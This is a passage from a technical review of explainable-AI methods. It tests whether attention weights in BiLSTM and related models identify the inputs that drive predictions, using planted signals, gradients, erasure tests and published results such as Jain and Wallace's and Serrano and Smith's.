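3. Train the model on the changed data.
4. Accept the model only if its accuracy on new examples is higher than any model could reach without the planted signal.

The limit in step 4 is

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1 - r)$$

A model that recognised every original label but missed the signal would be right 80% of the time with $r = 0.8$ and half the time with $r = 0.5$. The accuracy has to be measured on held-out examples, since a large network can memorise random labels in its training data. It also has to exceed the limit by more than chance variation. On 1,000 test examples with $r = 0.5$, guessing gives an accuracy between about 47% and 53% in 95% of cases.

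Passing this test shows that the model uses the signal, but not that it does so every time. A model that used the signal in 20% of examples and guessed in the rest would score 60%, far above the limit. By the same calculation, a model that scores 97% uses the signal in 94% of examples, so it makes sense to demand an accuracy close to 100%.

Setting $r$ to 0.5 also makes it clear which features should get the credit. At higher values, the original features predict the new label too, so a model can reasonably use both. Zhou and colleagues used the Shapley value to work out how much credit the planted features deserve. It is the accuracy a group of features adds, averaged over the possible orders of adding the groups. For a nearly perfect model, the planted features' share is at least $1.5 - r$. Any share from 0.7 to 1 is therefore defensible at $r = 0.8$, but the share has to be 1 at $r = 0.5$.

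### Every place that could carry the signal

Suppose the signal is a marker word at position 10 of every positive review, and negative reviews are unchanged. A model can recognise a negative review only by the marker's absence, so position 10 is decisive there too, although it holds an ordinary word. The reference set must include position 10 for both classes. Otherwise the check would wrongly count attention on position 10 of a negative review as a mistake.

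If the marker could appear anywhere, the model would have to check the whole review to know it was missing. Every position would then belong in the reference set, the attention mass on that set would always be 1, and the test would be useless. Planting something in both classes is better, such as one word for positive reviews and another for negative ones.

Planting a signal can also change the data outside the recorded positions. For example, inserting a word only in positive reviews makes them longer, which replacing a word avoids. Baer (2026) presents *xaitimesynth*, a software package that plants signals in time series and records their positions, and warns that a model may learn such artefacts instead of the intended signal.

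Standardising each series separately can leak the label into the steps that carry no planted signal, and this is easy to miss. For example, suppose each series is 150 steps of random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with 60 of the steps raised by 1 in one class and by 2 in the other. After each series is rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the untouched steps average about −0.36 in the first class and −0.57 in the second.

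*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) used these settings for one of its eight datasets and standardised each series separately, so its non-recurrent models may have used steps outside the marked window. Rescaling all series by the same constants keeps the signal from leaking into those steps.

### Articles in beer reviews

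Zhou and colleagues applied their procedure to a BiLSTM with additive attention, using 10,000 beer reviews for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They gave each review a random label, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative. Articles appear in both classes, each review's length stays the same, and nothing else in the review predicts the label.

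The model was more than 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention, a lift of 1.09. If they had received all the attention, the lift would have been almost 13. In the two reviews that Zhou and colleagues plotted, the weights on articles either did not stand out or stood out only from their immediate neighbours, and larger swings in weight across the review hid these small peaks.

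They also built two datasets with decoys. In one, the articles in the first half of each review depended on the label, while those in the second half were all "a" or all "the" at random. In the other, the halves swapped roles. The decoys are the same words as the signal but have no relation to the label, so an accurate model has no reason to use them. Zhou and colleagues trained 11 models on each dataset, all more than 97% accurate:

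| Dataset | Words | Share of all words | Mean attention mass | Standard deviation between runs | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | Informative articles | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Signal in first half | Informative articles | 4.1% | 15.9% | 25.7 | 3.9 |
| | Decoys | 3.8% | 5.9% | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Signal in second half | Informative articles | 3.8% | 12.0% | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| | Decoys | 4.1% | 12.6% | 9.3 | 3.1 |

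The lift of 3.9 is the highest in the table and probably the most misleading. Its standard deviation is larger than the mean, which suggests that a few runs, or only one, account for most of it. One run with 95% of the attention on informative articles and ten runs with about 8% would give almost exactly these figures. This breakdown is an inference, but the first model trained on this dataset did put all its attention on informative articles, and the pattern did not persist in the later runs. Someone who had trained only that first model would have concluded that attention identifies the signal almost perfectly.

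When the signal was in the second half, the decoys received as much attention as the real signal, relative to their frequency. A reader of the heatmaps might notice that articles stand out, but couldn't tell which ones mattered.

The signal itself wasn't hard to find. Zhou and colleagues trained models on the same reviews to select some of the words and then classify from those words alone. On the dataset without decoys, nearly all of these models selected the articles almost perfectly. With decoys, they still selected almost nothing but articles, although they sometimes picked a decoy and missed an informative article.

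### How the weights can miss the only evidence

This is probably because every hidden state can hold the label, not only those at the articles. At each position in a review, the left-to-right LSTM has read any article at or before that position, and the right-to-left LSTM has read any article after it, so one article anywhere is enough. If all the hidden states do hold the label, any set of attention weights gives the right prediction, and the model can learn the task without favouring the articles.

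This may also explain the attention on decoys. When the signal is in the second half, the right-to-left LSTM reads it before reaching the decoys, so the hidden states at the decoys can hold the label too.

This is inference, because the experiment measured weights and accuracy but not the content of the hidden states. Another possible explanation doesn't require the network to carry the label from the articles to the hidden states at other words. Suppose a review has 100 words, 8 of them articles, and only the hidden states at the articles hold the label, as $+1$ or $-1$. With uniform weights, the context vector contains $+0.08$ or $-0.08$. A classifier that multiplies this by 50 gets $+4$ or $-4$, which gives the correct class a probability of about 98%. The signal is frequent enough that the model doesn't need attention to pick it out.

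A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by applying the classifier to each hidden state on its own, as Tutek and Šnajder did with film reviews. If states far from any article predict the label, the BiLSTM has carried information about the label there. The researcher could also replace the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately and see whether the lift rises.

Under either explanation, the articles are decisive by construction, so a lift near 1 does not mean that a model did not use the marked inputs. The same caution applies to every low score on natural data.

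### A box in a hundred time steps

Researchers often check attention against gradients, which measure how much a small change in each input would change the output. Tests with planted signals show that gradients have their own problem in recurrent models.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, generated series with 100 time steps and 100 features per step, all random noise. In a known block of steps and features, the box, they added 1 to every value for the positive class and subtracted 1 for the negative class. They then trained LSTMs to tell the classes apart and computed the saliency of each input, meaning the absolute value of its gradient:

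$$\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t}\right| = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\, J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\right|, \qquad J_k = \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}$$

Here $S$ is the score for the class and $T$ is the last step. The product in the middle has one factor $J_k$ for each step between the input and the end. Ismail and colleagues show that for distant inputs each factor is roughly

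$$J_k \approx g_k \odot o_k \odot (1 - \tanh^2 C_k)$$

where $g_k$ is the forget gate, $o_k$ the output gate and $C_k$ the cell state. All three terms lie between 0 and 1, so the product shrinks as the distance grows. They call the result vanishing saliency.

A weighted Jaccard score measured how well saliency matched the informative inputs, with higher scores meaning a better match. The formula compares saliency with the absolute value of every input, including the noise, so even saliency confined to the box would score below 1. The ranking of the scores therefore matters more than their values.

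| Position of the box | Plain LSTM | LSTM with attention over hidden states | LSTM with attention over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 0.000 (accuracy 53.4%) | 0.048 | 0.103 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 0.000 (accuracy 98.6%) | 0.048 | 0.124 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 0.019 (accuracy 100%) | 0.045 | 0.110 |

Both models with attention were 100% accurate in every row. The plain LSTM's first result fails the acceptance test because the model was barely better than guessing, so it hadn't learned a signal that its saliency could reveal. The middle row is the useful one because the LSTM was almost always right and must have used the box, but its saliency didn't highlight the box at all.

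A simple memory shows how this can happen. Suppose it tracks 100 features separately, all of them informative in steps 31 to 70, and at each step keeps 0.9 of its content and adds the new input. At the end, the largest gradient inside the box is $0.9^{30}$, or about 0.04, compared with 1 for the last step. Each input in the box therefore has almost no influence on its own, but the box contributes in the same direction across 40 steps and 100 features, while the noise mostly cancels out. The sign of the 100 memories' sum gives the right class about 97% of the time.

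Ismail and colleagues scored gradients, not attention weights, so their experiment doesn't show whether the weights fell on the box. Their result does mean that if attention falls on an early input where the gradient is close to zero, the gradient may be wrong rather than the attention.

Ismail and colleagues found the same bias in brain scans, where they had no planted signal but knew that some steps were uninformative. Each recording contained a task period followed by a rest period, and models trained on the rest periods alone could not identify the task. Yet when inputs were ranked by their saliency in the plain LSTM, more than 70% of the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the plain LSTM's accuracy by only 2%, while removing the inputs that stood out in the model with attention over inputs lowered it by 6%.

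### Are planted signals too artificial?

The planted signal is artificial, since reviewers don't change every "a" to "the" when they like a beer. Natural evidence is rarer and more varied, and it usually appears with other cues that support the same label. A recurrent model may handle it differently, so the lift of 1.09 isn't an estimate for ordinary sentiment models. For example, Sen and colleagues found that a BiLSTM's attention agreed moderately well with human highlights on short reviews.

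The objection is weaker against a failure than against a success. The beer reviews show that an accurate model's high weights don't always mark the decisive inputs, so each case needs checking. A success on planted data supports the weights only for signals of a similar kind.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show that success in one setting can carry over poorly to another. They kept the real data with its natural labels and added 20% more examples, in which special tokens determined the label. They accepted a model if it scored close to 100% on test examples containing the tokens and a model of the same design, trained only on the original data, scored at chance on them. Their BiLSTMs averaged 99.95% on these examples and the comparison models 50%, while accuracy on ordinary examples fell by at most 0.6 points.

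They then tested several explanation methods, though not attention weights. For the BiLSTM, multiplying the gradient by the input ranked a single planted token first in every example. When the label depended on a token only if a second token was also present, the share of planted tokens among the top two fell to 0.76 on single sentences and 0.35 on long film reviews. A score of 0.35 is still far above chance for a review of about 200 words, but the drop could not have been predicted from the perfect score on single tokens. Each result comes from a single training run, which is a weakness given how much results varied between runs in the beer experiments.

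The planted signal can also be a relation between several inputs. Barić, Fumić and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions*, generated groups of time series with known rules for how each depends on the others. They trained four forecasting models with attention, three of them recurrent. Most predicted well, but their attention weights often pointed to the wrong dependencies. Only IMV-LSTM both predicted well and identified the dependencies well. It keeps a separate part of its hidden state for each input series, which fits the idea that the weights mislead because hidden states mix the inputs, although the models differ in other ways too.

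Some tests use text much closer to what a real model reads. Poerner and colleagues join fragments of real documents on different topics. If the model assigns the result to electronics, the most relevant word should come from an electronics fragment. Their second test uses grammar. In "the children with the telescope are home", the subject "children" makes the verb plural, and LSTMs can predict the verb's number from the preceding words with over 99% accuracy. Neither test gives the certainty of random labels, since a fragment about cars can contain a word typical of electronics.

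Even a realistic generator reflects what its designer thinks a signal looks like. Kendiukhov (2026) makes this point about the synthetic tests in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, a study of Transformers trained on gene activity, and treats those tests as a complement to real data.

### A dry run before the real model

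Zhou and colleagues recommend trying an explanation method on models that are certain to use known features before applying it to the model of interest. For a recurrent text classifier with attention, a dry run could go as follows:

1. **Labels.** Copy the real dataset and replace the labels with coin tosses. Keep the architecture and training settings of the real model.
2. **Signal.** Choose two neutral words that don't occur in the data, such as "Tuesday" and "Thursday". Replace one randomly chosen word in each text with "Tuesday" if the label is positive and "Thursday" if it is negative, and record the position. If the real evidence tends to be longer or more frequent, or to come near the end, plant something that matches.
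3. **Decoy.** Replace a second word with "Norway" or "Sweden", chosen without regard to the label.
4. **Scoring code.** Run the code on made-up weights that all fall on the signal. In a 20-word text the lift must come out as 20. Uniform weights must give 1.
5. **Acceptance.** Train the model and require at least 98% accuracy on new texts. Then swap "Tuesday" and "Thursday" in those texts, which should reverse nearly every prediction. A model trained on the same coin tosses without the signal should score about 50%.
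6. **Repetition.** Train ten models from different random starting points. Report the lift of the signal and the decoy for every run and for each class separately.
7. **A harder signal.** Repeat the test with a label that depends on two words, such as which of them comes first, and count both positions as decisive.

The separate scores for each class can reveal differences that an average over both would hide. Baer and colleagues found that explanation methods located the planted feature better in the class with the stronger or longer signal in seven of their eight datasets. For time series, Baer's package can generate the data and compute the attention mass, which is called "relevance mass accuracy" in the package.

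The results affect how to read a later comparison between the real model's attention and expert marks:

| Result of the dry run | Consequence for the real model |
|---|---|
| High lift for the signal in every run, decoy near 1 | A low score suggests that the model relies on something other than the marked inputs |
| Lift near 1 for the signal despite high accuracy | A low score is no evidence against the model |
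| High lift for both signal and decoy | A high score may only reflect the kind of word that attracts attention |
| High lift in some runs only | A score from a single trained model is unreliable in either direction |

The beer reviews without decoys belong in the second row. If a brewery trained the same kind of model on real ratings and found that its attention missed the words tasters marked, the brewery would have no grounds for rejecting the model.

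## Testing whether attended inputs drive the prediction

A trial on planted signals shows whether attention can locate a signal in models of a given design. To find out which inputs the real model relied on, a researcher has to change its inputs or its weights and measure how far the prediction moves. These tests need no expert marks. They also don't need the correct label, because inputs produce wrong predictions too.

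### Three tests and their formulas

The first test compares the attention weights with two other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace computed both for every word:

$$g_t = \left|\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t}\right|_{a}, \qquad \Delta_t = \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(x_{-t}),\, \hat{y}(x)\big)$$

The gradient importance $g_t$ is the rate at which the output changes with the input at position $t$ while the attention weights $a$ stay fixed. The leave-one-out importance $\Delta_t$ is the change in the output when the model runs again on $x_{-t}$, the sequence without the input at position $t$. The total variation distance (TVD) between two output distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For a yes/no prediction, it is the size of the change in the probability of "yes".

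The researcher ranks the positions by attention and by importance, then compares the rankings with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{T(T-1)/2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of positions that the two rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give a tau of 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.4 means 70% of the pairs are in the same order.

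The second test randomly shuffles the attention weights across positions, keeps the hidden states fixed, and computes a new prediction. Jain and Wallace did this 100 times per text and took the median total variation distance (TVD) between the new predictions and the original. Shuffling also gives a chance level for agreement with expert marks, but that procedure does not run the model on the shuffled weights.

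The third test erases positions in order of their weight. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores for a selected set of words $r$, where $m(x)_j$ is the probability of the class $j$ that the model predicted:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting the selected words, and sufficiency is the drop after deleting all the other words. Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.95. The probability is 0.40 without the five most attended words and 0.90 with only those five. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. Both are good results, since higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over five, selecting the top 1%, 5%, 10%,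 20% and 50% of the words.

### Erasing a weight or erasing an input

"Erasing a position" can mean deleting the input at that position and rerunning the whole network. It can also mean keeping the hidden states fixed, setting the position's attention weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1. In a recurrent model, the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the position drives the prediction.

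For example, in the toy model from the first section, the context vector $c$ is 0.522 when $x_2 = 1$ and every other input is zero, although step 2 has a weight of only 0.02 and step 5 has 0.90.

| Step | $c$ after setting its weight to zero | $c$ after setting its input to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.513 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.616 | 0.522 |

Removing the input at step 2 eliminates the whole signal, but removing its attention weight has almost no effect. Removing the largest weight, at step 5, slightly raises $c$.

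A short calculation explains these numbers. Let $S$ be the erased positions, $A$ their total weight and $\bar{h}_S$ the weighted average of their hidden states. After rescaling, the context vector changes by

$$c' - c = \frac{A}{1 - A}\,\big(c - \bar{h}_S\big)$$

So erasing weights has a large effect only if the weights are large and the erased hidden states differ from the overall average. At step 5 the first factor is 9, but the hidden state, 0.512, is close to the average, 0.522. If a BiLSTM has spread information about the answer across all its hidden states, every erased state resembles the average, and erasing any one has little effect.

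### Weak correlations in BiLSTMs

Jain and Wallace ran the first two tests on BiLSTMs trained to classify text, answer questions and compare pairs of sentences. They also trained models with a much simpler encoder that transforms each word separately, without combining information across positions. These models performed about as well as the BiLSTMs on the classification tasks.

The table gives the average tau between attention and each measure of importance. Where two values appear, they are for the two classes.

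| Dataset | Average words | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | No mixing, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| AG News (articles) | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
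| Diabetes (hospital summaries) | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Anaemia (hospital summaries) | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |

On 20 Newsgroups, the BiLSTM's attention weights and gradients rank about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is over 80% when the encoder does not mix information across words.

The high correlations in the last column are partly a result of the architecture. If the encoder doesn't mix positions, an input affects the context vector only through its own hidden state, so its attention weight is a factor in the gradient. This makes the comparison more informative, because people who read a heatmap as a map of the inputs assume that each input acts only through its own hidden state. In a BiLSTM, each input also acts through other hidden states, and the correlation falls.

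The share of texts with a statistically significant correlation is a poor measure of how strong the agreement is, because a weak correlation is easier to detect in longer texts. The correlation was significant for every diabetes summary but for only about 59% of the shorter SST sentences, although the average taus are similar.

The best-known example from Jain and Wallace's study is a film review that complains of "a waste of time". The BiLSTM gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention heatmap highlights "waste". Jain and Wallace then searched for very different weights that would leave the output unchanged. They found a set that highlighted "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter later disputed how much such a search can prove. The search was hardly necessary for this review, though, because randomly shuffling the attention weights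 changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

In this review, the prediction doesn't depend on the attention being on "waste", but the word itself may still matter. Both occurrences of "was" come earlier in the review, so the right-to-left LSTM has already read "waste" when it reaches them, and their hidden states may encode the same complaint. Deleting "waste" from the text would test whether the prediction depends on the word itself.

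Across the datasets, many texts had one position with a large attention weight, yet shuffling the weights barely changed the prediction. The size of the largest weight matters because shuffling nearly equal weights would have little effect in any model.

### A few decisive words among two thousand

The diabetes task was an exception. The model reads a hospital discharge summary and predicts whether the patient's record has the billing code for diabetes. Shuffling the attention weights often changed the prediction a lot when the model had predicted diabetes, but usually changed it little when the model had predicted no diabetes.

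Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are reliable signs of diabetes, and that the predicted probability drops when those words get too little attention. This fits the difference between the classes. If five words in a 1,858-word summary indicate diabetes, a random shuffle has a 0.3% chance of assigning the largest weight to one of them. If a summary has no such words, almost any arrangement of the weights gives the same prediction. The result also suggests that this BiLSTM didn't copy the evidence into all its hidden states.

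Attention looks worse for the diabetic patients, though, when judged by rank correlation. Its mean Kendall's tau with the gradient is 0.38 for them and 0.47 for the others, and with leave-one-out importance it is 0.38 and 0.44. Jain and Wallace describe agreement as better where a few words reveal the class, but these averages show the opposite.

The reason is probably that tau weights every pair of words equally. A summary of 1,858 words has 1,725,153 pairs, and only 9,275 of them, about 0.5%, include one of the five decisive words. Suppose attention and the gradient both rank those five words at the top but order the other 1,853 in unrelated ways. Tau is then about 0.005, although a reader of the heatmap would see exactly the right words. If attention instead moved the five words from top to bottom, tau would fall by only about 0.01. The difference between 0.38 and 0.47 must therefore come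 almost entirely from words that hardly matter.

This is less of a problem in short texts. In a 19-word sentence with two decisive words, about 20% of the word pairs include at least one of them.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to tau, and that attention may agree with the other measures only on the top few words. They give two reasons to doubt that noise explains the low correlations. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, and attention without mixing did well on the same texts. Both are good evidence that the order of the minor words isn't random, but they don't show that attention failed to rank the major ones highly. Two measures can agree about 1,853 minor words whether or not attention ranks the other five at the top.

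A researcher with a reference set can avoid the problem by comparing only the top $k$ positions, where $k$ is the number of marked positions. Marking positions in advance resolves what Jain and Wallace saw as the main difficulty with such a comparison, which is choosing $k$.

### Erasing sentences until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used the third test and erased attention weights rather than words. They chose this because it is a less demanding test, in which the weights only have to rank the hidden states that enter the attention layer, regardless of how the encoder has already transformed the words.

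Serrano and Smith tested attention over sentences, mainly in hierarchical attention networks with bidirectional GRUs. These models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. For each text, Serrano and Smith erased the attention weight of the most attended sentence and, in a separate test, that of another sentence chosen at random.

In most cases neither erasure changed the decision (89.6% on Yahoo, 87.7% on Yelp, 87.1% on Amazon and 84.2% on IMDb). The texts averaged only 4 to 16 sentences, so each erasure removed a sizeable part of the text. When only one erasure changed the decision, it was usually that of the top-weighted sentence. On Yahoo, erasing the top-weighted sentence was the only one of the two to change the decision in 8.7% of cases, and erasing the random sentence was the only one in 1.3%.

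They also measured the change in the output distribution with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 0.69. The top-weighted sentence nearly always had a larger effect than the random sentence. But even when its weight was 0.4 higher, the two effects were often almost the same. A higher weight therefore suggests a larger effect, but not how much larger.

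Next, they erased items one after another until the decision changed, in one of four orders: random, by attention weight, by gradient, or by the product of gradient and weight. The gradient was of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, not each input. They also tested models with a single attention layer over all the words, and versions that used convolutions or no encoder instead of GRUs.

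If a ranking is good, removing inputs in that order should change the decision after few removals. Attention order usually took fewer removals than random order but more than gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models that had an encoder, gradient order gave a smaller decisive set than attention order for over half of the test texts. In all 16, gradient order gave the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention order did.

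Gradient order's advantage over attention came from longer sequences of removals. When Serrano and Smith looked only at the first item removed, gradient order changed fewer decisions than attention did in 14 of the 24 models. So the highest attention weight identifies an influential item fairly well, but attention ranks the remaining items less well than gradients do.

How soon a model changed its decision as words were removed depended heavily on its encoder. Recurrent models with attention over words often kept their decision until a large share of the words had been removed. Convolutional models, in which each hidden state sees only two neighbours on either side, changed their decisions much sooner. Models without an encoder changed sooner still, and in those models attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. Jain and Wallace's correlations show a matching pattern, though they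 come from a quite different test.

### When two inputs carry the same evidence

A model can use an input without needing it. For example, a post might have three sentences, where the first two each mention a goalkeeper and the third is neutral. Their hidden states are 1, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, and the model calculates the probability of "sport" as $\sigma(10(c - 0.5))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Either mention of a goalkeeper is enough for the model to predict "sport", so the model computes an OR of the first two sentences.

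| Sentences erased | $c$ | Probability of "sport" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.986 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.993 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.007 |

The attention weights are as good as they could be, but erasing any one of the three sentences barely changes the prediction, so leave-one-out importance is close to zero for all of them. Erasure reveals the evidence only when both goalkeeper sentences are removed, which gives the pair a comprehensiveness of 0.98. Testing sufficiency also helps, because keeping only sentence 1 gives a probability of 0.993, which shows that this sentence is enough by itself.

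Real texts often repeat information this way. The invented hospital record from the second section names atrial fibrillation in three lines, so deleting the discharge diagnosis would still leave two mentions. The fact that 84% to 90% of decisions did not change is therefore weak evidence against attention. Serrano and Smith give this explanation themselves, but they still found the figures surprising for texts with so few sentences.

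Repeated evidence doesn't explain why removing inputs in a different order can change the decision with fewer removals. For the goalkeeper post, removing inputs in attention order takes two removals to change the decision, the fewest possible. If attention ranked the evidence well, its order would pass this test however often the evidence was repeated.

A second explanation is that attention weights have no sign. In another three-sentence text, the weights are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and the hidden states are −1, 2 and −0.2. The model predicts "positive" if $c$ is above zero, and here $c$ is 0.21. Removing sentences in attention order starts with sentence 1, which raises $c$ to 1.20 because that sentence was evidence against the prediction. The decision changes only after sentence 2 is also removed. Removing them in gradient order starts with sentence 2, which lowers $c$ to −0.75 and changes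 the decision immediately.

Gradient order needs one removal to change the prediction, and attention order needs two. But erasing sentence 1 moves $c$ by 0.99 and erasing sentence 2 moves it by 0.96, so attention ranked the effects correctly by size. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their test defines importance by influence towards the winning class, and that attention might do better under a definition that counts influence towards any class. It is unclear how much of the gap this accounts for. A researcher could find out by repeating the comparison with inputs ranked by the absolute value of the gradient.

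### Deleting the words themselves

DeYoung and colleagues deleted words from the input to test whether the words highlighted in a heatmap drive the prediction, as most readers assume. Using the BiLSTMs on top of BERT described earlier, they ranked the words by attention, by gradient, by LIME, and at random. LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions on many altered copies of the same text. The table shows comprehensiveness averaged over the five cut-offs, where higher is better.

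| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| eSNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Ranking words by attention clearly beats ranking them at random on film reviews, but only barely does so on other datasets. On eSNLI, keeping only the most attended words preserved the prediction less well than keeping random ones, with sufficiency scores of 0.583 and 0.487 respectively (lower is better).

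Attention matched the human rationales better than the gradient did on four of the five datasets, but it was less comprehensive on all five. Choosing the more plausible method, the one closer to the experts' marks, would therefore usually have meant choosing the less faithful one.

LIME's lead is less impressive than it looks, because LIME learns from the model's behaviour on altered texts, which is also what the test measures. Its lead does show that these models relied on some words much more than others, so the low scores for attention can't all be due to repeated evidence. Some of the gap between LIME and attention may also come from BERT mixing information across tokens.

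### Gradients and unnatural inputs

Neither Jain and Wallace nor Serrano and Smith treats gradients as the ground truth about importance. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to an input, while people usually want to know what would happen without the input. In the goalkeeper post, the output is already close to 1, so small changes to any sentence barely move it. Gradients in LSTMs can also nearly vanish for early inputs, as the experiments with planted boxes showed. A low correlation between attention and gradients therefore means that at least one of them is a poor measure of importance, but more evidence is needed to tell which.

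Erasing words is a change of the right size to test, but it creates inputs that the model never saw in training, such as reviews with half their words missing. If the probability drops, the cause may be the lost evidence or the broken text. Deleting the same number of random words gives some idea of the damage from broken text alone. On the film reviews, keeping only randomly chosen words lowered the probability by an average of 0.330, compared with 0.097 when only the most attended words were kept.

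Erasing attention weights leaves the text intact but can produce unusual context vectors. Serrano and Smith rescale the remaining weights so that the vector doesn't shrink towards zero. However, this multiplies those weights by $1/(1-A)$, where $A$ is the total weight erased. Erasing 90% of the attention therefore makes each remaining state count ten times as much.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this concern into their definition of faithfulness. An explanation has to meet two conditions. Its scores must predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance:

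$$\big|\Delta_{\text{observed}} - \Delta_{\text{predicted}}\big| \le \xi$$

They call this agreement. The second condition, validity, requires that the model was trained to handle the altered inputs used in the test. Their own model, Steerling-8B, is a Transformer trained to fill in masked words, so a masked word is a normal input for it.

By this standard, a raw attention weight isn't yet a testable explanation. It has no sign or scale, so it can't be used to predict a particular change in the output. In the formula for erased weights, the predicted change also depends on how far the hidden state lies from the average, so anyone using attention as a testable explanation has to report both the weight and that distance.

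The validity condition would be easy to meet in a recurrent model. The researcher could replace a random share of the words with a blank token during training, then use the same token to erase words in the test. The researcher would have to do this training before the model goes into use, because a model retrained with blanks may rely on different words from the original.

The amount of text erased can also skew the results. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) examined a softer form of erasure in Transformers that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. On IMDb reviews, random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency and attention got 0.052, where higher is better. But random scores left the model with an average of 80 words, compared with 17 for attention.

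Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. Attention then beat random scores on sufficiency for the language model Llama, averaging 0.493 against 0.427 over five datasets. On comprehensiveness, it still scored slightly lower than random, at 0.768 against 0.779. The problem would be extreme for a recurrent model's raw attention weights, which sum to 1, so the uncorrected method would keep an average of one word per text.

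An erasure test on a BiLSTM can either let the model recompute its attention after the erasure or hold the attention at its original values. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed when computing gradients but let the model recompute them for leave-one-out scores. If a deleted word's attention moves to another mention of the same fact, the test will show a smaller effect with recomputed attention than with fixed attention.

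### Changing attention in newer models

Recent experiments have tried to change a model's behaviour by changing its attention. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention that Transformer language models give to articles, prepositions and punctuation, and confirmed that it had increased by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models. In OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances and losses at long ones roughly cancelled out. The larger Llama model got worse, though that result comes from only two runs.

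Inserting new commas at clause boundaries often did help. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these words matter through what their hidden states contain, not through how much attention they receive. They checked the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90, so the null results are less certain.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that contain a false claim. The Transformers it studied attended more to the claim when they answered wrongly, which suggested that the claim caused the errors. But reducing attention to the claim while the models answered didn't consistently help. The hidden states of the other words in the prompt already contained information from the claim. In a BiLSTM, information also spreads between the hidden states of different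 words, and this happens before the attention layer.

Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) report a positive result in *CVTA*. They predict patients' next measurements with attention over the latest value and trend of each clinical variable. No recurrent encoder comes before this attention, so each weight belongs to one variable. Erasing the three largest weights and rescaling the rest, as Serrano and Smith had done, raised the mean squared error by 0.0417. Erasing the three smallest changed it by about 0.00001, and they concluded that the weights are faithful.

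The first number is good evidence that the most attended variables matter, but the second adds very little. If the three smallest weights are close to zero, the factor $A/(1-A)$ is too, and erasing those variables can't have much effect whatever they contain. In one published example of a creatinine prediction, the three largest weights add up to 0.91, so removing them would multiply the remaining weights by about 11. Some of the extra error may come from that distortion.

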